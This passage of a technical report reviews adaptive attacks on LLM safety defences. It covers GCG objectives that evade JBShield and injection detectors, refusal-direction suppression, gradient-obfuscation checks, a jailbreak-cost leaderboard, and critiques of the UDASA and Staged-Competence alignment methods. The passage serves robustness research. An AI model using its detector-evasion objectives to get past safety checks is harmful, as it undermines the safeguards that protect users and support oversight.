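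Developers can test their defence with an adaptive attack but give the attack the wrong objective. JBShield is a detector that measures two signals in a model's internal activations, one for harmful content and one for jailbreak attempts, and flags a prompt only if both exceed a threshold. Its developers tested it with a modified GCG that tried to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second, and reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B. But an attacker needs to keep only one signal below its threshold, so strengthening the second did not help the attack avoid detection.

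Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed a better objective. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations, and that GCG suffixes work by suppressing it. Their attack explicitly suppressed both that direction and JBShield's signal for harmful content, but did not target the jailbreak signal. It succeeded in 46.2% of cases on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. The simpler variants they tried first did not consistently evade the detector. Recalibrating JBShield with more examples didn't stop the attack either, which suggests that the weakness is the two-signal rule itself.

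They then built a replacement that compares the refusal direction across several layers and positions in the text. Their best attack using full knowledge of the new design had an ASR of 7% and took 13 times as much computation. The result is promising, but they were testing their own defence, as JBShield's developers had been.

For agents that use tools, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences with white-box access. They mostly used GCG and changed its objective to suit each defence. Against a detector, they minimised

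α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

where L_attack is low when the agent starts to carry out the injected instruction, L_detect is low when the detector considers the text harmless, and α sets the balance. The detection rate of one fine-tuned classifier dropped from 61% to 1% for an agent built on Vicuna 7B and to 10% for one built on Llama 3 8B. Another detector, which simply asked the Vicuna agent's own model whether the text contained an attack, went from 34% to zero.

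All eight defences had an ASR above 50% on every agent they were tried on. The original hand-written injections had succeeded in 56% of cases on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent. These results show that each defence can fail, but not that it had no effect, because the hand-written injections were not optimised. An optimised attack on the undefended agents might have succeeded more often than the attacks on the defended ones.

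One of the eight defences partly resembles self-alignment. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own responses from cases where it had resisted an injection, though unlike in UDASA, the training inputs contained attacks. This cut the ASR of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%, but GCG raised it back above 50%. The fine-tuning still seemed to leave some resistance, since GCG often made the agent produce the target opening without completing the harmful action.

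### Hidden gradients

Researchers working on image classifiers had already learned that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. A defence can block this search by making the classifier less sensitive to small changes. It can also block the search just by making the gradient unreliable, in which case the adversarial examples still exist and another method may find them.

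*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

The gradients failed for three reasons, and each had a remedy. Some defences included a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker can run that step normally and substitute a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient from a single run was misleading. If f_r is the classifier with random choices r, the attacker averages over n runs:

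∇ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ f_rᵢ(x)

The remaining defences passed the image through a long chain of computations, which made the gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control. The attacker can again use an approximation, or reformulate the problem to avoid differentiating through the chain. A wrapper such as RAIN would create at least the first two problems for anyone who tried to compute gradients through the whole procedure.

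The most deliberate case was a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then made the network's output jump, so the gradient at any point was almost useless for predicting the output nearby. Combined with adversarial training, the defence was supposed to keep 50% accuracy under attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Standard adversarial training alone would have done better, since a model trained that way still had 47% accuracy in Athalye and colleagues' tests, under attacks of about the same size.

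Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient:

- Attacks that take a single step do better than attacks that take many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attacker allowed to change the image without limit still doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
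- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Such a sign can appear in a defence's original results. One defence encoded each pixel as a row of zeros and ones, and its developers reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. Yet adversarial examples copied from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, which should not happen if the white-box attack works properly. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding.

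These checks can reveal a flawed test, but passing them doesn't prove that the test is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to assume that a defence showing none of them was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can pass all five checks and still get most of its apparent robustness from obfuscated gradients. They focused mainly on defences that add noise to the network.

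The signs need some adjustment for language models. A suffix has no natural size limit comparable to the limit on pixel changes, although a longer suffix or search should not make an attack run directly on the target less successful. Black-box attacks also often beat GCG on undefended models, because gradient search over discrete tokens is weak. A better check for a self-aligned model is to run both GCG and a black-box attack before and after training. If GCG's ASR falls sharply and the black-box attack's ASR hardly changes, the training has probably made the gradient less useful without removing much of the weakness.

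### Why developers' own adaptive tests fell short

By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defence for image classifiers also tested it with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got around all of them with well-known techniques. Many of the developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

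Several evaluations had a more basic problem because the attack's objective did not measure success. Even a perfect search would have failed, since the input that scored best on the objective did not fool the system. Attacks on language models run the same risk when they use GCG's target string as the objective. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues often found that one or two components of a complicated defence provided most of its protection, and they targeted those components.

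They concluded that a person has to design each adaptive attack, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) showed that software could do part of the job. Its tool assembled attacks from reusable parts to suit each of 24 defences. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the standard automated test on ten of them and did about as well or better on the others. Researchers have since begun using AI agents to search for new attack algorithms, which should make thorough adaptive tests easier to run.

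### From these defences to self-alignment

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke is a self-alignment method, so the results are relevant to UDASA and RAIN only to the extent that these two methods resemble those defences.

The broken defences are most like UDASA and RAIN in how they were tested. Many of them also had good results against fixed prompts or a generic algorithm. Nasr and colleagues remark that defences with near-zero attack success rates on such benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. The broken defences also use very different mechanisms, from added text to retrained weights, so one bad design can't explain all the failures. The three training defences failed even though their models, unlike those in UDASA and RAIN, had seen attacks during training.

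Of the twelve defences, Circuit Breakers is the closest to a retrained model facing jailbreaks. The attack success rate against it rose from 8% to 100% on HarmBench. According to Derya and Sunar, another group had also reached 100% with only three changes to an attack from Circuit Breakers' own evaluation.

The strength of this prediction depends partly on how the twelve defences were chosen, and they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, finding no survivors would be compatible with up to 22% of published defences surviving, by the same calculation as for zero successes in a small test. Nasr and colleagues picked well-known defences to cover a range of techniques, and chose for each the attack they thought most likely to work. They left out agents that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because an injection can't change the plan and the attack would have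 failed in most of their scenarios. That protection comes from restricting what the system can do, which self-alignment doesn't attempt.

The two older studies chose their targets differently. Tramèr and colleagues selected defences before they knew the outcome and reported on all of them. Athalye and colleagues covered nearly every defence of one type from a single conference. The two defences that performed as their developers claimed both used adversarial training.

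A second objection is that Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with very large resources, but their search attack, at least, needed few queries to the target. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with an added defence, the median number of queries before the first success was between 14 and 46, depending on the defence and excluding cases where the search failed. A standard GCG run evaluates 256,000 candidates for a single suffix. The amounts of computation are not directly comparable, because each step of the search also calls a large model to write and rate attempts, but the search did not require a government's resources.

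The difference in tasks is a better reason for caution. Ten of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection, where the attacker may want something as ordinary as an email sent to the wrong address. That request isn't harmful in itself, so a model can't rely on recognising dangerous content. In a jailbreak the request is usually plainly harmful, and a model that has become better at recognising harm may resist a wider range of wordings. Only RPO, Circuit Breakers and JBShield provide direct evidence about jailbreaks here.

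The claims also differ. A defence with a reported ASR near zero has failed if an attacker reaches 50%. UDASA and RAIN are claimed only to improve on the same model without them, and part of that improvement could survive even if both versions are easy to break. The record therefore gives good reason to expect that UDASA and RAIN can be broken, but weaker reason to expect that they add no resistance. To settle the second point, testers have to run an adaptive attack on both versions. If it succeeds nearly every time on both, the ASR won't show a difference, and testers have to compare how much effort each version took to break.

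### Cost as a measure of robustness

MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the search results on the two models can be compared. Retraining had a small but real effect, mainly on how long the attack took. The search succeeded in 100% of cases on the original model and 96% on the retrained one, while the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37.

Athalye and colleagues would not count this as robustness, because they consider a defence that takes ten seconds to break no more robust than one that takes one second. But attackers outside a laboratory have limited time, money and skill, and may be caught or give up. In the contest, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Some submissions still succeeded, but an attacker who needed that many attempts against a real system would give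 its operator many more chances to notice.

Willison takes the opposite view of prompt injection. He considers stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will find whatever gap remains. Much depends on whether attackers have to repeat the work of finding a jailbreak for each request. If a jailbreak works on many requests, one person can do that work and everyone else can copy the result.

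Davies's testers measured how long it took to find jailbreaks, and the times differed widely between topics. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, and capability scores explained about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to the engineering effort developers put into safeguards.

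FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a ranking based on cost. For the first edition, in July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) randomly combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 attacks. These were tried on the latest flagship models of four companies, using requests for help with attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

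| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs come from the announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and are lower bounds. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least several hundred attempts on average. The real cost could be far higher, or no attack of this type may work at all. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

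The effort needed to find a jailbreak depends strongly on who is attacking. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those that one experienced tester put together. These counts are probably not inflated, because in a check against 600 human labels, the judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers.

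All 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded any method that revises an attack in response to the target, because running one against every model and request would have cost too much. By this report's definitions, the leaderboard is a broad fixed-prompt test, and the two models that held up have passed only that kind of test. FAR.AI's own earlier work shows how much such a test could miss. Its *model evaluation* page describes STACK, which defeats a series of filters one layer at a time. STACK had an ASR of 71% against a system on which conventional attacks never succeeded.

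The leaderboard also tests whole deployed systems. Timm and colleagues sent requests to the companies' services, where filters and monitors may block an answer whatever the model itself would have said. They credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on such layers. The cost of an attack therefore doesn't prove whether a model's alignment training is good or poor. To find out what self-alignment adds, a tester would have to add or remove it while holding every other layer constant, and measure how the cost changes.

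## Training ordered by uncertainty: the UDASA method

UDASA changes only the model's weights, so it gives a fairly clean measure of what self-alignment adds. A tester can attack the same model before and after training, with no filter or monitor affecting the results. Sun and colleagues did this with two sizes of Vicuna and measured a lower attack success rate for both after training.

In UDASA, a model writes five answers to each prompt, and automatic scorers estimate how uncertain or unsafe each answer is. The best answer and one of the others form a preference pair. The model trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starting with the pairs whose scores differ most and ending with near-ties. Sun and colleagues credit this ordering, called a curriculum, with the gain in robustness.

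### An earlier use of uncertainty in alignment

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning for Language Model Alignment*, had already used uncertainty to adjust how strongly a model learns from each example. They asked GPT-4 to rate the uncertainty of every example in a fine-tuning dataset. A technical question with one correct answer should get a low rating, and an open-ended conversation a high one. The rating then set the amount of label smoothing. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of each wanted token towards 1, while label smoothing aims a little lower and leaves some probability for other tokens. For an example with uncertainty u, the smoothing value was

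v = min(c · u, 0.99)

where the constant c keeps the average smoothing across the dataset at a chosen level, such as 0.1. The model therefore learned more strictly from examples with a clear right answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether smoothing alone helped. Llama 2 7B averaged 64.9 on four general benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning, 64.3 with the same smoothing for every example, and 69.2 with smoothing set by uncertainty. In another test, they replaced GPT-4's ratings with a measure of how improbable each text was under the trained model. On a dataset of 6,000 examples, this measure raised the average only from 65.9 to 66.5, while GPT-4's ratings raised it to 69.5, so most of the benefit came from the stronger outside judge.

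They ran no jailbreak tests. Sun and colleagues do not cite this work, but UDASA applies a similar idea to preference training and also relies on outside judges.

### Three scores for each answer

The training prompts come from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 general instructions. UDASA prompts the model for five distinct, independent answers to each instruction and computes three scores. The scores normally fall between 0 and 1, and higher scores mean a worse answer.

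The semantic score measures how much the five answers differ from one another. Sentence-BERT, a separate model, turns each answer into a vector e, and similar meanings give similar vectors. With N answers, the score is

u_sem = 1 − [2 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers, of which there are ten when N is 5. Sun and colleagues read disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model does not understand the prompt well. But the prompt asks for distinct answers, so the score also reflects how well the model followed that instruction. The published algorithm computes the score once per prompt and gives all five answers the same value, which means that it cannot by itself make one answer rank above another.

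For the factual score, UDASA uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The first text is the prompt and the second is the answer. The score is

u_fact = P(neutral) + P(contradiction)

or, equivalently, 1 minus the probability that the prompt implies the answer. This is an odd test of factual accuracy. A question about the capital of France does not imply that the capital is Paris, so an inference model could reasonably call the correct answer neutral and give it a score near 1. An answer that mostly repeated the prompt might do better.

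The value score is simply the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the answer is unsafe:

u_val = P(unsafe)

Sun and colleagues suggest OpenAI's moderation service as one possible classifier.

UDASA is only partly self-alignment, because the model writes its own training answers but three other models rate them. Developers usually train inference models and safety classifiers on human-labelled examples, so human judgement still influences the training indirectly, even though nobody labels the UDASA data. RAIN fits the term better, since the model evaluates its own text.

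UDASA then combines the scores. Each one receives a weight from the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = e^(uᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ)

u = α_sem · u_sem + α_fact · u_fact + α_val · u_val

The highest score gets the greatest weight, so a serious problem of one kind counts for more than it would in a simple average.

### From scores to training stages

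For each prompt, the answer with the lowest combined score becomes the preferred answer, y⁺. UDASA picks the rejected answer, y⁻, at random from the other four. The gap between them is

Δu = u(y⁻) − u(y⁺)

DPO then trains the model to favour y⁺ over y⁻ by minimising

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference copy, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so DPO can reduce it without making the preferred answer more probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls proportionally more.

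The gap, Δu, determines when a pair enters training. The first stage uses pairs with Δu above 0.7, the second those above 0.4 and up to 0.7, and the third the rest. Sun and colleagues reason that clear preferences give the model a stable start, while ambiguous pairs could mislead it early but make it more robust later. They chose the two thresholds because these gave the best average of harmlessness and helpfulness on LLaMA 30B. Each stage begins with 500 warm-up steps and ends after one pass through its data or 3,000 steps, whichever comes first. The learning rate rises from 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the first stage to 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the second.

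### A worked example

Suppose two answers to a prompt both have semantic and factual scores of 0.1. The classifier is certain that the first is safe and that the second is unsafe, so their value scores are 0 and 1. The combined scores are

u(y⁺) = (0.1e^0.1 + 0.1e^0.1 + 0) / (e^0.1 + e^0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.07

u(y⁻) = (0.1e^0.1 + 0.1e^0.1 + e) / (e^0.1 + e^0.1 + e) ≈ 0.60

The gap is 0.53, which puts the pair in the second stage instead of the one meant for clear preferences, even though this preference is about as clear as they get in safety training.

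That is true whatever the other two scores are, because the largest possible gap between two answers that differ in only one score is e / (e + 2), or about 0.58, which occurs when the other scores are all zero. Since answers to the same prompt share a semantic score, a pair can reach the first stage only if the rejected answer does badly on both of the remaining scores. Even in the most favourable case, the classifier has to give the rejected answer at least a 64% chance of being unsafe, and few answers to Alpaca's mostly harmless instructions are likely to meet that condition. If the semantic score is 0.4 or more, no pair can reach the first stage.

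A pair with one safe answer and one dangerous answer can also end up in the last stage. Suppose the inference model rates both answers as neutral, giving each a factual score of 1, and the other scores stay the same. The combined scores become 0.59 and 0.85, and the gap shrinks to 0.26, so UDASA would treat the pair as a near-tie.

If Sun and colleagues ran the method as they describe it, the first stage may have been almost empty and the curriculum much closer to ordinary DPO than it appears. They do not report how many pairs each stage contained. They also seem to have computed some scores differently from the published formula. To check the scoring, they wrote four answers to a question about why water is wet and compared the combined scores with human ratings. One answer has individual scores of 0.8 and 0.1, so the formula gives a combined score of at least 0.44 whatever the third score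 is, but the paper reports 0.39. The human rating for that answer was 0.44, and the combined scores for the other three were within 0.03 of their human ratings. Four answers to one harmless question are very little evidence that a high score indicates a good response to a dangerous request.

### The attack results

Sun and colleagues ran GCG on Vicuna 7B and 13B as a white-box attack and as a transfer attack. For the transfer attack, they optimised one universal suffix on both models together, then reused it. Each cell below gives the ASR in per cent, scored first by GPT-4 and then by people.

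| Model | Method | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | No added method | 85 / 84 | 80 / 80 |
| Vicuna 7B | RAIN | 72 / 73 | 55 / 54 |
| Vicuna 7B | UDASA | 61 / 64 | 49 / 51 |
| Vicuna 13B | No added method | 83 / 80 | 79 / 75 |
| Vicuna 13B | RAIN | 38 / 39 | 32 / 30 |
| Vicuna 13B | UDASA | 29 / 31 | 26 / 27 |

On the 7B model, most white-box attacks still succeed after UDASA. The 13B model improves far more: its attack success rate, as scored by GPT-4, falls by 54 percentage points, compared with 24 for the 7B model. RAIN shows a similar jump with model size, which Li and colleagues plausibly explain by larger models judging their own text more accurately. That explanation does not apply to UDASA, which gets its scores from outside models, and Sun and colleagues do not offer another.

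The white-box result is more informative because the attack's gradients cover the whole defence. The transfer test is harder to interpret because the suffix was optimised on Vicuna 7B and 13B, which are also the models in the table. Sun and colleagues' description suggests that they optimised it before the UDASA training. If so, the test on the original models did not measure transfer, and the test on the trained models reused an old suffix, when almost any retraining could stop some old suffixes from working.

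The similar success rates of the two attacks also raise doubts about the white-box search. On the 13B model with UDASA, suffixes optimised on the trained weights succeeded 29% of the time and the reused suffix 26%. A search on the current weights would normally have a larger advantage. The small difference does not prove that the search failed, because universal suffixes can be unusually strong, as Zou and colleagues found on Llama 2. Still, a longer search is worth trying.

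A strength of the study is its human evaluation, which ten people with bachelor's degrees, none of them authors, carried out over two weeks. Automatic judges are often unreliable on attacked models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which leading judges did no better on average than a coin flip under conditions typical of robustness tests. In the UDASA results, GPT-4 and the human raters never differ by more than four percentage points. The gain is slightly smaller by the human scores in all four comparisons. For the white-box attack on the 7B model, for example, it is 20 points instead of 24. GPT-4 may have been slightly too generous to the trained models, but judge error does not explain most of the gain.

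Chance does not explain the improvement over the original models either. The paper does not report the number of requests, but with 100 independent requests per model, the 24-point fall on Vicuna 7B would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 36 points. The 11-point advantage over RAIN on the same model is less certain. Its interval would be about −2 to 24 points with 100 requests, and about 5 to 17 points with all 520 AdvBench behaviours.

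### Doubts about the baseline

For the comparison models, all four GPT-4 scores that Sun and colleagues report for RAIN are identical to the rates Li and colleagues published two years earlier. So are three of the four scores for the models with no added method, and the fourth differs by one point. Sun and colleagues' truthfulness and sentiment figures for the same methods all differ slightly from the earlier ones, as one would expect from a rerun. They don't comment on the matching attack figures, which they may have taken from the earlier paper, but they also give human scores for RAIN, which would require actual answers to rate.

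It matters because the two groups may have used different attacks. Li and colleagues ran GCG for 100 steps. Sun and colleagues mention only its default settings, which meant 500 steps in Zou and colleagues' experiments. If Sun and colleagues reused the old baseline and ran 500 steps on the UDASA models, their own method faced a longer attack, and the true gain could be larger than the table shows.

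Differences in software could have the opposite effect. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as chat format and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, mishandling one invisible whitespace token in the target string lowered the ASR by 28%. If only the UDASA runs had an error of that kind, it could account for the whole difference on Vicuna 7B, though not on the 13B model. Such details would matter much less if the same software was used to attack every version of the model.

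The paper also cites the wrong AdvBench, a framework for attacking banks' fraud-detection systems. Sun and colleagues almost certainly used the usual harmful requests, since they cite Zou and colleagues for GCG and say that they follow earlier work, but the citation error leaves the exact set of requests uncertain.

Sun and colleagues posted the paper on 23 July 2025 and had not revised it by January 2026. No other group appears to have published a replication.

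### Whether the curriculum caused the gain

Sun and colleagues suggest that learning from progressively harder pairs makes training more stable, and that this stability makes the model more resistant to attack. They tested the first claim by varying the number of stages, and also removed each of the three scores in turn. The table shows the average of the GPT-4 and human scores. Harmlessness and helpfulness are rated from 1 to 10, and the other two columns are percentages.

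| Version of UDASA | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthful and informative | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 5.9 | 6.1 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Two stages | 6.4 | 6.5 | 69.4 | 74.3 |
| Three stages, all scores | 7.0 | 7.2 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Four stages | 6.8 | 6.9 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| No semantic score | 6.7 | 6.3 | 67.8 | 75.6 |
| No factual score | 6.6 | 6.7 | 67.4 | 76.7 |
| No value score | 6.7 | 6.6 | 69.5 | 77.5 |

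The experiments did not test any of these versions against jailbreaks. They measured harmlessness by the quality of answers to provocative prompts without an optimised suffix, and a model can improve on such prompts while remaining just as easy to attack. The results therefore cannot show that the curriculum lowered the ASR.

Even as evidence about ordinary behaviour, these results are hard to interpret. The one-stage version scores 5.9 for harmlessness, while the same LLaMA 7B model without any alignment training scores 6.1 from GPT-4 and 6.3 from people. One-stage training therefore seems to have made the model slightly worse than no alignment training. Sun and colleagues attribute this to instability from introducing difficult pairs too early. But poor tuning of the one-stage run could also explain its low score, because the number of stages affects the learning rate, the number of warm-ups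 and possibly the amount of training, since the limit of 3,000 steps applies to each stage separately. In this comparison, the three-stage version used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 and scored 7.0 for harmlessness, well below the 7.9 in the main results.

The results of removing individual scores are also puzzling. The value score is the only one that measures safety, yet dropping it lowers harmlessness by 0.3, no more than dropping the semantic score and less than dropping the factual score. Dropping the semantic score has the largest effect on helpfulness, even though that score is the same for every answer to a prompt and acts mainly by moving pairs between stages. This could mean that the training order matters a great deal or, since the paper reports no repeated runs, that results vary this much from one run to the next.

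A simpler control would train on the same pairs for the same number of steps in random order. *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), an earlier paper on uncertainty in preference training, included such a comparison, and training on the least uncertain pairs first worked significantly better than random order. This makes the idea behind UDASA's curriculum plausible, but the paper measured instruction following, so its result doesn't show whether ordering helps against attacks.

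### Preference training without a curriculum

Sun and colleagues did not attack a model trained with plain DPO, but other groups have, and their results show how much DPO can change the attack success rate without a curriculum.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) used a DPO baseline trained on pairs of safe and harmful answers to dangerous requests. On HarmBench, GCG's ASR fell from 30.7% to 13.3% for Llama 3 8B and from 19.0% to 14.8% for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The relative drop on Llama was twice as large as UDASA's on Vicuna 7B. Its training pairs were much more relevant to jailbreaks than Alpaca's general instructions, so plain DPO on UDASA's own pairs might achieve less.

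UDASA's training might even make the model easier to attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested Tulu 3 8B, an open model with a separate version available from each stage of training. They ran only ten steps of GCG, with 128 candidates per step, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step. The ASR rose from 31% after supervised fine-tuning to 52% after the DPO stage that followed. It also rose, from 42% to 75%, for an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, so the increase was not limited to gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO had overfitted to preference data that contained few attacks. UDASA's data also contains few attacks.

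These experiments don't settle how UDASA's preference training affected the results. The training alone may have produced the whole gain, or the choice and order of pairs may have prevented the deterioration seen in Tulu 3. Neither experiment shows a change as large as the 54 points on Vicuna 13B, so that result is especially worth repeating with a plain DPO control.

### Other possible causes

A change in how answers begin could also lower GCG's success. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* compared token probabilities before and after training and found that DPO mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer. GCG's target string covers exactly those tokens, so DPO could obstruct the search without making the model much less willing to help. Results on other attacks fit this explanation. For Llama 3 8B, a multi-turn attack had an ASR of 52.1% both before and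 after DPO.

UDASA could have a similar effect through style alone. Sun and colleagues say they generated their alignment data with LLaMA 7B, a model without chat training, but they do not explain whether the Vicuna models learned from their own answers or from LLaMA's. Either way, training on five-answer lists from a special prompt might make a familiar opening such as "Sure, here is" less likely.

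The attack may also have been too weak to find the remaining vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues measured a white-box ASR of 85% on the original Vicuna 7B, while Zou and colleagues reached 99% with 500 steps. If Sun and colleagues used fewer steps, some of the attacks that failed on the UDASA model would probably have succeeded with more. If a training method only slows GCG down, the difference in ASR between the original and trained models would be clear at 100 steps and much smaller at 500. Running the same search for longer on both models would show whether the resistance lasts.

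Changing the attack can matter even more than extending it. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. This training lowered the ASR of the prompt-rewriting attack from 98% to 75%, but GCG's ASR rose from 36% to 67%. The only published attack results for UDASA are for GCG.

Finally, the trained model may refuse more requests of every kind. In the dual-objective study, DPO raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive refusal, from 40.9% to 45.6%. Sun and colleagues report that UDASA raised GPT-4's helpfulness rating of LLaMA 7B from 5.9 to 7.7, which is evidence against a general loss of usefulness. But they measured helpfulness on LLaMA and robustness on Vicuna, and did not test either model on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

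## Curricula and confidence rewards under attacks re-run on the trained model

The UDASA experiments had no plain DPO control and used only one attack algorithm. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) include that control and four more attacks in their tests of a related method, Staged-Competence. They trained three models with DPO on the same preference pairs, either in random order (plain DPO) or from easy to hard (Staged-Competence). Averaged over the models and five attacks, the ASR was 37.4% after plain DPO and 20.9% after Staged-Competence. Three of the five attacks ran a new search against each trained model.

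### How Staged-Competence orders the pairs

Staged-Competence takes its training pairs from two public datasets in which people had compared answers, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, whereas UDASA has the model write its own training answers. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the answers and kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which removed 88% of the 92,840 pairs.

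The datasets needed this much filtering because the answers they label as preferred are not always safe. PKU-SafeRLHF marks the safer of two answers even when both are harmful, and 82% of its preferred answers were unsafe. HH-RLHF often marks the more helpful answer, so in one pair a refusal to give out a senator's home address is labeled the worse answer. Training on such pairs would teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

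The model's own contribution is the measure of difficulty. Before training, it answers every prompt, and a small encoder turns its answer ŷ, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻ into vectors. The preference alignment margin is the difference between two similarities:

m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

The preference alignment margin classes a pair as easy if the model's answer is already closer to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. UDASA instead treats a pair as easy if the scores of its two answers are far apart, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) does much the same with quality ratings. The two measures can give different results. When a refusal is paired with detailed criminal instructions, the better answer is obvious, but the pair is hard by the preference alignment margin if the untrained model would have written the instructions.

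Training then follows a competence schedule, which Platanios and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2019. At step t of T, the trainer draws examples at random from the easiest fraction c(t) of the data, where

c(t) = min(1, √(t(1 − c₀²)/T + c₀²))

and c₀, the starting fraction, is 0.01. The pool reaches half of the data after a quarter of the steps. It grows more slowly after that, because each new example takes longer to come up in a larger pool.

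Staged-Competence also changes DPO's reference model, which normally stays fixed. It divides the pairs into three groups by difficulty, trains on each group in turn with the competence schedule, and makes the current model the new reference at the start of each stage. DPO makes large updates on a pair until the model separates the two answers better than the reference does, and then the updates shrink. Resetting the reference returns that advantage to zero, so the harder pairs produce large updates even if they resemble pairs the model has already learned. However, the parameter β then only keeps the model close to its latest reference, so after three stages the model can end up much further from its starting point than it would with a fixed reference.

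### What each part of the curriculum adds

Kumar and colleagues compared five training methods on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. They started from copies whose built-in refusals other developers had removed, so any refusal in the results would come from the new training. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, they trained each model once with each method and ran two attacks. One replays GCG suffixes. The other, a prefilling attack, starts the answer with the first 20 tokens of a known harmful answer and lets the model continue.

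The table shows how much each method changed the average ASR of these two attacks relative to plain DPO, in percentage points. Curri-DPO is an earlier curriculum method.

| Method | Order of the pairs | New reference at each stage | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | −10.7 | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool | No | −12.7 | +4.0 | −9.1 |
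| Curri-DPO | Three groups, random within each | Yes | −8.1 | −12.0 | −5.4 |
| Staged-Competence | Three groups, growing pool within each | Yes | −18.8 | −27.1 | −13.8 |

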